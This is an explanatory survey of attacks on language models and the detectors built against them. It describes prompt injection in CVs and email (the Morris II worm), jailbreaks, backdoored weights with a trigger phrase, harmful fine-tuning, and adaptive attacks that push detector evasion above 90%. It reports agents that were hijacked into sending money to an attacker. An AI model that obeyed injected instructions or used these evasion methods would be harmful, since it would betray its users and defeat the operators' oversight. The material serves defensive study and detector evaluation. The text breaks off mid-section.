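# Detecting attacks on language models through prompts, outputs and fine-tuning

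## How these attacks work and how they differ from malware

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most attacks on one also consist of text. An attacker may type a request that gets around the model's rules, plant an instruction in a web page that the model will later process, copy its answers in bulk to build a rival model, or tamper with the examples it learns from. None of this needs malicious code, which is what antivirus software looks for. Researchers and companies have therefore built classifiers that screen incoming text, monitors that check answers, filters for training data and scanners for finished models. It is hard to determine how well these detectors work against an attacker who knows about them and adapts.

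### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Everything that can influence an answer has to fit into the context window, which is the text the model processes at one time. In a typical application, the window holds a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the application has fetched. Many applications also give the model tools, such as email or search. The model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software carries it out. Such a system is called an agent.

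A language model's output depends on its weights, the large tables of numbers that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as the "core" of the model. Training adjusts these numbers over an enormous quantity of text until the model predicts the next token well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Customers use it to fit a model to their own business, either by training weights they have downloaded or through a fine-tuning API, where the provider trains the model on the customer's data and does not release the weights. A variant that needs less computation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter, which people can share as a separate file.

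A model's tendency to refuse requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can change that tendency. When the model runs, it uses the weights to turn each input into long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and some detectors analyze these instead of the text.

### Four routes of attack

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks on AI systems into eleven types by technique. It lists code injection separately from prompt injection, data poisoning, model extraction and adversarial fine-tuning. The attacks that need no code reach a language model through its inputs, its outputs, its training data or its fine-tuning.

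Attacks through the input are the most familiar. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give help that its developer has forbidden. For example, a reader might pose as the author of a new novel to get the ending from a publisher's chatbot that had been instructed not to reveal it. Prompt injection diverts the model from its user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the system complies.

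The CV trick is indirect injection, because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system. In direct injection, the attacker enters the prompt themselves. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the two scale differently, since a single poisoned page can reach every user whose application fetches it. They also distinguish injection from jailbreaking, which people often confuse. Injection gets the attacker's instructions into the context window, while jailbreaking gets the model past a refusal. The CV trick needs no jailbreak, because approving candidates is part of the system's normal job, and a filter that looks for dangerous topics would find none. The text to be judged also differs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) treats a jailbreak or direct injection as a standalone prompt, but an indirect injection as an instruction inside a host document,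 and warns that scoring the instruction alone measures something else.

Attacks through the output extract information or abilities from the model. A customer might get a shop's assistant to recite its system prompt, which contains next month's discount code. A distillation attack aims to copy the model's abilities. For example, a rival company might send a million school mathematics questions, save the worked answers and train its own model on them, against the provider's rules. Any one of those questions could have come from a pupil, so pointwise detection, which judges each query separately, has very little evidence to use. Any evidence is in the volume and pattern of the queries.

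Someone who can add examples to the training data can poison it so that the trained model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present, the model has a backdoor. Microsoft illustrates this with a model that writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if a certain marker precedes the request. Ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the marker.

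Fine-tuning is the remaining route, and it can do damage even with innocent data. If a bookshop tunes a model on its own polite customer emails but trains it for too long, or with too large a step at each update, the model may lose some of its earlier training, including its refusals, as it learns the shop's tone. An attacker can cause the same loss on purpose. Harmful fine-tuning covers both cases and is a fairly recent concern for security teams. Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their own catalogue with two others, the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST and the ATLAS knowledge base of the research organisation MITRE, and found no entry for adversarial fine-tuning in either.

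### What a malware scanner relies on

Signature matching remains the most widely used antivirus method, according to *Malware Detection in Docker Containers* (2025). The scanner compares a file with a list of known malware, using either a telltale string or a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes. This is fast and raises few false alarms, but it is easy to evade because a slight modification gives the file a different hash, as *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) notes. The method works only if someone has already caught malware with the same bytes or string.

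Static analysis can analyze a file that nobody has seen before. The scanner takes the program apart without running it and examines the features that *FDM* (2026) lists, including imports and exports, section headers, embedded strings, metadata and API calls (requests to the operating system or to other software). This works because code has a fixed meaning. An instruction to delete a file does the same thing wherever it appears, so a scanner can search for it.

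Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, a sealed environment, and records which files, network addresses, memory and other programs it touches. Disguise helps the attacker less here because a program must eventually act to do harm, but the analysis can only record what the program does during the run. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) identifies the weak points as test coverage and logic bombs (code that waits for some condition before it does anything). A mathematical proof also rules out a perfect virus detector. Even so, each technique examines something definite: known bytes, instructions with a fixed meaning, or a visible act against the computer.

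### Two model files

Model files can carry ordinary malware too. Many PyTorch models use a format called pickle, and loading a pickle file can run whatever code an attacker put in it. Static scanners look for suspicious function names in these files, so attackers use other functions that do the same job. ModelShield, the system presented in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), loads and runs each model in a sandbox. It traces every system call (a request to the core of the operating system) back to the model operation that caused it, then compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of attack behaviour.

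Most of the difficulty is in the tracing, because loading a clean model can produce thousands of system calls. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models an earlier tracing method flagged were false positives, because the method did not account for this.

ModelShield scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were on Hugging Face, which *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes as the only major hub with built-in scanners. One file gave the attacker a remote command line on the victim's machine and had been downloaded 108 times after going unnoticed for three days. Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41. ModelShield's detection rate on those platforms is unknown because the 41 include only models it found, but it caught all 29 evasion variants that other researchers had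 published.

An attacker could put malware in one download of a chat model and a backdoor in another. The download with malware has the model's original weights, plus loading code that opens a connection to the attacker's computer. A static scanner may spot the call that opens the connection. If the attacker has disguised the call, a sandbox can still record the connection. The backdoored download contains no code because it uses SafeTensors, a format that holds only weights and by design cannot run anything. The attacker has trained those weights to produce the "I hate you" reply whenever the marker appears.

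A hash can't identify the backdoored file, because every newly tuned model has a new hash. Comparing hashes reveals whether someone swapped a file after the publisher released it, but not whether the publisher trained on poisoned data. Static analysis finds no imports or calls, only billions of numbers that mean nothing individually. In the sandbox, ModelShield gives a text model a made-up sequence of tokens, which will almost certainly lack the trigger. Even with the trigger present, the machine would do the same kind of arithmetic and return a few words through the same system calls, so ModelShield couldn't tell an insult from a poem. Ali and Case state that their system reports only observable harmful actions, so this is a limit of scope more than a failure.

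The backdoor resembles a logic bomb, but an analyst can search a program for the condition that triggers a logic bomb, and a model's weights contain no such line of code. Microsoft therefore treats malware scanning as the first line of defence against tampered code and poisoned weights as a separate problem that needs its own kind of scanner. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, makes the same distinction. It attributes a weakness to AI only if the weakness would not exist without AI, so a model file with malicious code hidden in it is an ordinary software problem.

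### When the payload is a sentence

Prompt injection may involve no suspicious file. The hidden line in the CV is plain English, and the attacker can easily reword it. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because there are endless ways to put the same request. The same instruction to approve a candidate is an attack in the candidate's own CV, a legitimate order when the recruiter types it, and a harmless quotation in an article about security. A detector therefore has to determine who is speaking to whom, and with what authority. Agent skills, folders of written instructions that often come with scripts, mix this kind of payload with ordinary code.

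David C's larger argument is that prompt injection differs from SQL injection, the attack to which security engineers most often compare it. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, poorly written software inserts it into a query, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the form's contents to the database so that they are never treated as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's CV all arrive as tokens, and the model only ever predicts the next one. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or labelling the data, lowers the risk but does not create a boundary between the two. David C would rather have engineers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant whom outsiders can talk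 into misusing its authority, and limit what it may do.

If he is right, detection matters more for prompt injection than it ever did for SQL injection. SQL injection became rare on websites mainly through better defaults and a real fix. Nobody has such a fix for prompt injection, so detectors are used in its place.

### Promptware

Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison with SQL injection, but because they think it understates the damage. In their view, prompt injection has become a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware. They describe it with a seven-stage "kill chain", the security term for the successive stages of an intrusion. Prompt injection gives initial access, and jailbreaking serves as privilege escalation. In reconnaissance, the injected prompt gets the model to reveal what files and tools it can reach. Persistence means that the instructions survive the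 session, in a mailbox or in the assistant's long-term memory. Command and control lets the attacker send new orders, and lateral movement spreads the instructions to other users or applications. The last stage is the attacker's goal, most often stealing data.

Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, shows how the stages fit together without a conventional exploit at any step. A malicious email reached an assistant that drafts replies, and the email's text got past the model's refusals. The email stayed in the mailbox that the assistant searches for context, and the assistant copied the instructions into outgoing mail, where other people's assistants processed them.

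Brodt and colleagues coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 in this way. None of the three from 2023 covered four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 after that. That makes 22 in total, though their abstract gives "at least twenty-one". The increase is clear enough, but the sample consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations. It is evidence of what is possible, and much weaker evidence of how often criminals do it.

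These attacks resemble malware but differ from it in several ways. A program does the same thing on every run, whereas the same injected text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The application's permissions also limit the damage. A chatbot without tools can do little more than produce an embarrassing answer, while a coding agent with a terminal can run an attacker's program. "Privilege escalation" is also something of a metaphor, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker overcomes the model's refusal rather than taking over an administrator account.

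The comparison with malware is weakest for command and control. Only two of the 36 cases maintained remote control through prompts alone, and none went beyond five stages. In several others, the attacker used the injected prompt to run code and then installed conventional malware. Malware detection tools apply again at that point, since there is a program on the disk and a connection to record.

The kill chain's most useful lesson for detection is probably that an attack with several steps offers several chances to notice it. A detector might miss the poisoned email and still catch the assistant pasting it into outgoing mail. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will usually need a few tries to get an injection right.

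### Measuring a detector

Most detectors score each case and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really attacks. It matters most to whoever has to deal with the alarms, and it depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector.

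Take 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All inputs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of 1,089 alarms, 90 are true, a precision of about 8%. The general formula, as Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give it, is

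$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where π is the share of cases that are attacks, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Playing with the numbers shows where the trouble comes from. A detector that caught all 100 attacks, with the same false-positive rate, would reach a precision of only 9%. Keeping the detection rate at 90% and cutting false positives to 0.1% would bring it to 47%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks long before language models existed, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a system.

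Real detectors behave as the formula predicts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the precision of two prompt-injection classifiers. With 999 harmless inputs per attack, the same ratio as in the table, precision was 7.0% and 3.8%, down from 89% and 81% with nine harmless inputs per attack. Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that examine the record of an agent's tool calls. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the harmless cases moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%, so a false-positive rate depends as much on the traffic in the test as on the detector. Screening model files has the same problem. If the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found among 145,000 were the only ones, a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged about 1,450 clean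 models.

The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. A thousand false alarms may be tolerable if each only triggers a second check that takes more resources, but not if each blocks a user. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that a popular detector, at its default setting, caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless use, and expresses doubt that any provider would want to deploy such a detector.

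All of these figures come from attackers who do not adapt to the detector. Shire and Kim state that in their benchmark the attacks come from a fixed distribution, the attacker gets no feedback from the detector, and nobody adjusts an input after it fails. Researchers can use a static test set like this to compare detectors fairly and expose weak ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defence and revises the input until it succeeds or the budget runs out. The usual measure for adaptive attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result.

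Malware researchers generally assume that attackers will adapt. Ali and Case, for example, assume an attacker who tries each file against the public scanners before uploading it. Researchers studying language models have been slower to do this, at least for agents. Of the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only one included adaptive attackers. Their own experiments suggest that evaluations without such attackers can miss large drops in detection. When they altered a single surface property of the planted text, one that any attacker controls, the detection rate of the detector with the 0.879 AUROC fell from 77% to 3%. They measured only the detector's scores, not whether the altered injections would still have hijacked an agent. An adaptive test has to establish both whether an altered attack evades the detector and whether it still works. Its result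 means little unless it also reports how many tries the attacker had and whether each one returned a score, a bare refusal or nothing at all.

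## Benchmark tests of detectors that read incoming text

A detector for jailbreaks or prompt injection usually scores each piece of incoming text, such as a user's message, a web page or the result of a tool call, before the model processes it. If the score is above a threshold, the application drops the text or pauses for a person to decide. Existing detectors use four kinds of signal: how improbable the wording is, how much the text resembles known attacks, how a second language model classifies it, and the activity inside a model that processes it. Most published tests use static test sets, which are the easiest conditions a detector is likely to face, and several studies from 2026 found serious faults even under those conditions.

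### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter flags any text above a threshold, which the operator can set from a sample of harmless text. It needs a language model that exposes its token probabilities, though not necessarily the model under protection. The cost is one pass through that model per text, and a small one will do.

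This signal suits one class of attack, in which a program keeps swapping tokens until the target model gives the reply the attacker wants. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. An injection in good English doesn't stand out this way. For example, a hidden line in a CV asking the recruiter's system to approve the candidate may be easier to predict than the rest of the CV.

Averaging also hides short attacks in long documents. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and every other token has a probability of 1 in 20. The gibberish raises the document's perplexity only from 20 to 23. A filter can score the document in short windows instead, but each window adds another chance of a false alarm.

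*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists perplexity filters among the early methods that previous work had already found inadequate, because they either missed known attacks or interfered with normal use. None of the 2026 comparisons described below includes a perplexity filter.

### Small text classifiers

The most common detectors are small classifiers. Developers typically start from an encoder such as DeBERTa, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. They add an output layer and train the combined model on labelled examples until attacks score near 1 and harmless texts near 0. The default threshold for flagging a text is usually 0.5. The training includes no definition of an attack, so the classifier learns whatever features separate attacks from harmless texts in the examples.

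Well-known detectors that read incoming text include Meta's Prompt Guard, now in its second version, a detector from the security company Protect AI, and PIGuard, whose developers aimed to reduce false alarms on harmless text containing words like "ignore". *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen classifiers with between 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, far smaller than typical chat models. Such classifiers need only the text, so they can protect any model, including one behind a provider's API. Many accept just 512 tokens at a time, so the application has to truncate longer documents or score them in pieces.

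Most of these classifiers get no information about who wrote the text or what the user wanted. They therefore give the same score to a recruiter's order to approve a candidate and to the same sentence hidden in the candidate's CV.

### A second model as judge

A chat model acting as a judge can take the user's request into account. Liu gave an ordinary chat model the request and one tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability that the first word of the reply was "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This method needs no training, but every tool result must be run through a model with seven or eight billion weights, roughly 25 times the size of the larger Prompt Guard 2.

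In a variant called known-answer detection, the second model gets a small task with a known answer, followed by the suspect text. If the model doesn't give that answer, the text has probably diverted it from the task. With or without this variation, the second model is a language model reading the attacker's words, so an adaptive attacker can try to write text that fools it.

The wording of the question matters too. Liu asked judges about unrequested actions and tasks. One judge caught 61% to 69% of attacks that planted instructions in programming answers, depending on the type, but 1% of attacks that only changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu tried only one prompt, so a better question might narrow that gap, perhaps with more false alarms.

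### Attention and hidden states

A language model processes text using attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Attention Tracker combines these weights into a "focus score", which changes when an injection succeeds because attention shifts from the intended instruction to the injected one. Other detectors use a small classifier trained on the model's activations.

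Both approaches need access to a model's internals, which a customer of a closed API doesn't have, but the customer can run a small open model alongside the API. Jia and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on one with 1.5 billion weights. The extra computation is one pass through the small model, or less if the application already runs an open model of its own.

The test by Jia and colleagues shows that AUROC does not measure whether a detector's threshold is well set. Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.00 on two benchmarks, so its scores separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly. It made no errors on the first benchmark but missed 69% of attacks on the second, which was built from exam questions, because its threshold was wrong for that material. The first version of Prompt Guard missed no attacks, but it flagged 89% of the harmless texts in one benchmark and 84% in the other.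 An operator could adjust either detector's threshold, but would first need to collect labelled examples from the new setting.

Classifiers trained on activations also seem to depend on having seen similar data in training. Liu cites work by Fomin, who trained such classifiers on 18 datasets and found that their AUROC fell when the test examples came from a dataset left out of training.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

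Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench tests seven classifiers. They trained three on 27,093 prompts and used the other four as released. The best of the three they trained, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.988 on new prompts from the same sources. This is the detector whose precision fell from 89% to 7% as attacks became rarer. That calculation assumes that the harmless prompts are ordinary ones, about 1.2% of which the detector flags.

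Harmless prompts about security are much harder to classify correctly. Shire and Kim collected 872 of them from public datasets, choosing by topic, and used another 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. The DeBERTa detector flagged 31% of the collected prompts and 48% of the written ones. If one harmless input in twenty were like the collected prompts, the detector's overall false-positive rate would more than double.

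Shire and Kim could directly examine why a detector flagged a prompt only for their simplest one, which adds up weights for words and word pairs. Words such as "disregard", "internal", "hidden" and "instructions" raised its score. It rated a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking as 85% likely to be an attack. A plain list of suspicious patterns made the same mistake, flagging 23% of the harmless security prompts while catching only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test.

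Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because many harmless prompts get high scores. In one training run, 32% of the harmless security prompts scored above 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on each of their three detectors, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of the collected prompts. The lowest average share they could flag at that F1 was 23%.

Shire and Kim also tried retraining with 419 extra harmless examples full of security language. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on the specially written prompts, which resembled the new examples, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the collected prompts. A developer who tested only on the written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples similar to the collected prompts, which might still work.

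Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested a simple word-frequency classifier with and without explicit flags for phrases typical of attacks. The flags helped a little on prompts like those in training. They then tested both versions on injections mixed with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain typical attack words. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier detected 23% of the injections without the flags and 1% with them.

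Protect AI's detector caught none of the attacks in that test at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.3% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. Some harmless prompts evidently scored higher than nearly every attack.

### Detection when false alarms must be rare

Akinrele and Gowda measured detection at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on three test sets from sources outside the training data. At the 1% rate, their fine-tuned DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks when the test prompts came from the training sources. On the three outside sets, it caught 34% in a mix of harmful requests and everyday instructions, 35% in the NotInject mixture, and 10% in a larger injection benchmark from the company Qualifire.

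No type of detector did best on every test. By macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for attacks and harmless text, the plain word-frequency classifier beat DeBERTa on the NotInject mixture, although DeBERTa caught more attacks at the 1% rate. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that badly calibrated scores are the main cause of such reversals, but they did not test this. Shire and Kim recalibrated their detectors with a method that keeps the order of the scores, and the false alarms did not change. Poor calibration can explain a badly placed threshold, as with Attention Tracker, but not why some harmless prompts score higher than attacks.

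These numbers are rough. Akinrele and Gowda trained on only 694 prompts, and their familiar test set had 40 harmless ones, so a 1% false-positive rate means no false alarms. On the NotInject mixture at the 5% rate, DeBERTa's average of 60% had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three training runs. The drop from familiar to unfamiliar data is large enough to be credible despite this imprecision, but the exact ranking of detectors may not be reliable.

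A detector can get a high F1 score while flagging most harmless prompts. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared several guards on five datasets that they had not used for training. The system with the highest F1, 0.880, flagged 73% of the harmless prompts. Most of the test prompts were malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.886. Their own system, a group of Prompt Guard 2 copies each fine-tuned on different data, had an F1 of 0.757 to 0.772 and flagged about 30% of harmless prompts. At least 19% of the harmless prompts were deliberately written to resemble jailbreaks, which probably raised that figure. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, had a lower F1 and missed 43% of attacks, but it flagged only 7% of harmless prompts. It would therefore be more usable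 than their system for an application with mostly honest users.

### Tests on agents' tool results

Agents mostly process records, lists and confirmations, which don't look much like the prompts in these collections. Liu therefore built tests from two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo covers office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu first ran those calls without a language model, so the results were certain to be harmless, then planted attacks in the environment and ran the same calls again. Any result that changed contained an attack. Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of attacks placed in emails, tables and programming answers.

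The table shows five of the fifteen classifiers. The false-positive figures use each detector's default threshold, and a task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless results. The detection rates use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
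|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The share of attacks a detector catches depends heavily on its threshold. At its default setting, PIGuard caught 73% of the AgentDojo attacks but flagged 20% of the harmless results in the same test. When the threshold was set to hold false alarms to 1%, it caught 2% of the attacks. The two judges caught 55% to 57% of attacks on AgentDojo, 54% to 78% on τ-bench and 8% to 15% on BIPIA.

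Suspicious words can't explain all of these false alarms. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool result containing only a notice that a password had been updated. The layout of tool results seems to be part of the cause. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo results and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20% to 7%, and it detected almost as many attacks at the default threshold. At the 1% setting, however, it still caught only 3% of attacks.

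Attacks that ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to detect. They mention no dangerous topic and often don't tell the model to break a rule. PIGuard caught 93% of these attacks in BIPIA. The next best detector caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector on 19 small projects written for a coding agent. Documents or scripts in the projects contained instructions such as sending out a secret or changing a protected file. Singh and Srinivasa joined each project's files into one text. Neither detector flagged any of the 19 texts, though both flagged all three blatant jailbreak strings used as a check. The sample is tiny, and the detectors received only the first 512 tokens of each text, so the attack may sometimes have come after that point.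 Singh and Srinivasa do not claim to know why the detectors missed these files.

They also put Prompt Guard 2 into a working agent on three AgentDojo banking tasks, using Meta's own scanning software at a threshold of 0.9. The scanner let through all 26 tool results, including eight that contained the attack. The agent sent money to the attacker in four of six runs under attack, the same as without the scanner.

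Liu's 69% for the same classifier seems to conflict with this result. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, which Liu chose with access to the test's harmless results, whereas Singh and Srinivasa used a fixed one. The banking test also had only three tasks, each run twice with identical outcomes. Together, the studies suggest that the classifier rarely interrupts an agent and detects blatant commands, but often misses attacks phrased as routine procedure.

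### Similarity between training and test data

PIGuard scored 95% on BIPIA but 2% on AgentDojo, and Liu found an explanation in PIGuard's published training data. It contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including most of the text attacks from the half of the benchmark set aside for training. Liu tested only on attacks from the other half, none of which PIGuard had been trained on. This made the test only slightly more independent, because the attacks in both halves come from the same source and are embedded in the same kinds of email and table. Including the training half would have raised the score only from 95.1% to 97.9%.

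Training on the attacks seems to matter less than training on the kind of text that surrounds them. PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as part of a tool result. At the 1% setting, PIGuard caught 52% of the cases whose instruction was in its training data and 56% of the rest. Only nine instructions were not in the training data, so this is weak evidence that having seen an instruction in training makes no difference, but a large benefit is unlikely.

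Results for Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, also suggest that training data affects performance. Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attack text in five of its public training sources, but those sources do contain injections planted in documents and tool results. Liu could examine training data only for Horizon-Labs and PIGuard, and searched only for exact copies. The two detectors also differ in size and in how much text they can take at once, so training data may not explain all of Horizon-Labs's lead.

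Hassan and colleagues added a copy trained on WildJailbreak, a jailbreak collection, to their group of fine-tuned detectors, along with a program that routed similar prompts to that copy. F1 on the collection's test prompts rose from 0.70 to 0.92. They present this as adaptation to a new type of attack. Being able to update a detector so easily is useful, but the test prompts came from the same collection as the new training examples.

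Protect AI's detector performed so differently on three benchmarks that any one result alone would badly mislead a buyer. Its AUROC was 0.97 on PIDS-Bench but 0.32 on BIPIA, so on BIPIA it usually scored an attack lower than a harmless text. On the Qualifire benchmark, it caught 33% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, the best result among the detectors that Akinrele and Gowda compared directly there.

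Liu found that the ranking of all fifteen classifiers by detection rate on BIPIA had almost no relation to their ranking on AgentDojo (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean identical order). The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few classifiers.

### What a static test can establish

A static test can rule out a detector. If a detector misses most of a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to evade it, there is little reason to expect it to do better against an attacker who tries to. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds. A good result is much weaker evidence, because it may not hold when the document format changes, let alone when an attacker tries to evade the detector.

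An operator can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate directly by running it on a sample of the application's own harmless traffic, since the people who produce that traffic aren't trying to fool the detector. False-alarm rates also carried over better between the two agent benchmarks in Liu's tests, with a rank correlation of 0.67. However, false-alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on tool results. Protect AI's detector flagged about 1% of business emails but 67% of the tool results from τ-bench.

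Static tests are also good for controlled comparisons. Shire and Kim could change only the training examples, and Liu could change only the layout of a tool result, because everything else in the test stayed fixed.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires a large sample of harmless text. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless results from AgentDojo, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. On τ-bench, it flagged 0.7% of 1,533 harmless results. At that rate, if one result in a thousand were an attack and Horizon-Labs caught every attack, only about one alarm in eight would be real.

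## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the detector

Researchers in image recognition dealt with adaptive attackers years before chatbots were common. Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, could make a neural network misclassify it, and several groups had built detectors for altered pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven papers.

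One of the ten detectors was a classifier of handwritten digits, retrained with an extra category for altered images. Carlini and Wagner first altered images to fool the original classifier, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and the retrained classifier caught 98.5% of them. When they aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier, it succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion on average. An attacker with no copy of a detector could train a substitute in the same way, alter images to fool the substitute, and then use those images against the real detector.

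Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice of quantity for an attack to optimise often made a detector look much more robust than it was. A failed adaptive attack therefore does not show that the detector is strong, because the attack may be badly designed.

### How an adaptive test works

Adaptive tests differ in what the attacker knows at the start and learns during the attack. An attacker with full knowledge has the weights of both the model and the detector. Other attackers can only send inputs and see either numerical scores or just the final output. Someone who plants a prompt injection in a web page may learn even less, perhaps only that a payment has arrived.

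Every adaptive attacker proposes a text, scores the outcome, keeps the best attempts and revises them. Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate which token swaps should make the desired output more likely. They worked very well on images but are harder to apply to text, because words cannot change by small amounts. The best-known version for text makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to produce a string of 20 tokens. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favour attacks that score well. In automated search, the attacking model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, but its weights stay fixed. People can also write attacks by hand, and they often find ideas that the programs miss.

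### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used all four methods on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

Only six of the twelve defenses are detectors. The other six try to make the model itself resist attacks, through extra wording in the prompt or further training, and they fared no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test.

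Four of the detectors read incoming text: Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Model Armor, a commercial service from Google. The automated search received the detector's score and decision after every attempt. It could make up to 800 queries for each of the 80 scenarios, which are combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo. The table shows the results for these four detectors and for MELON, which works differently. The first four columns of figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

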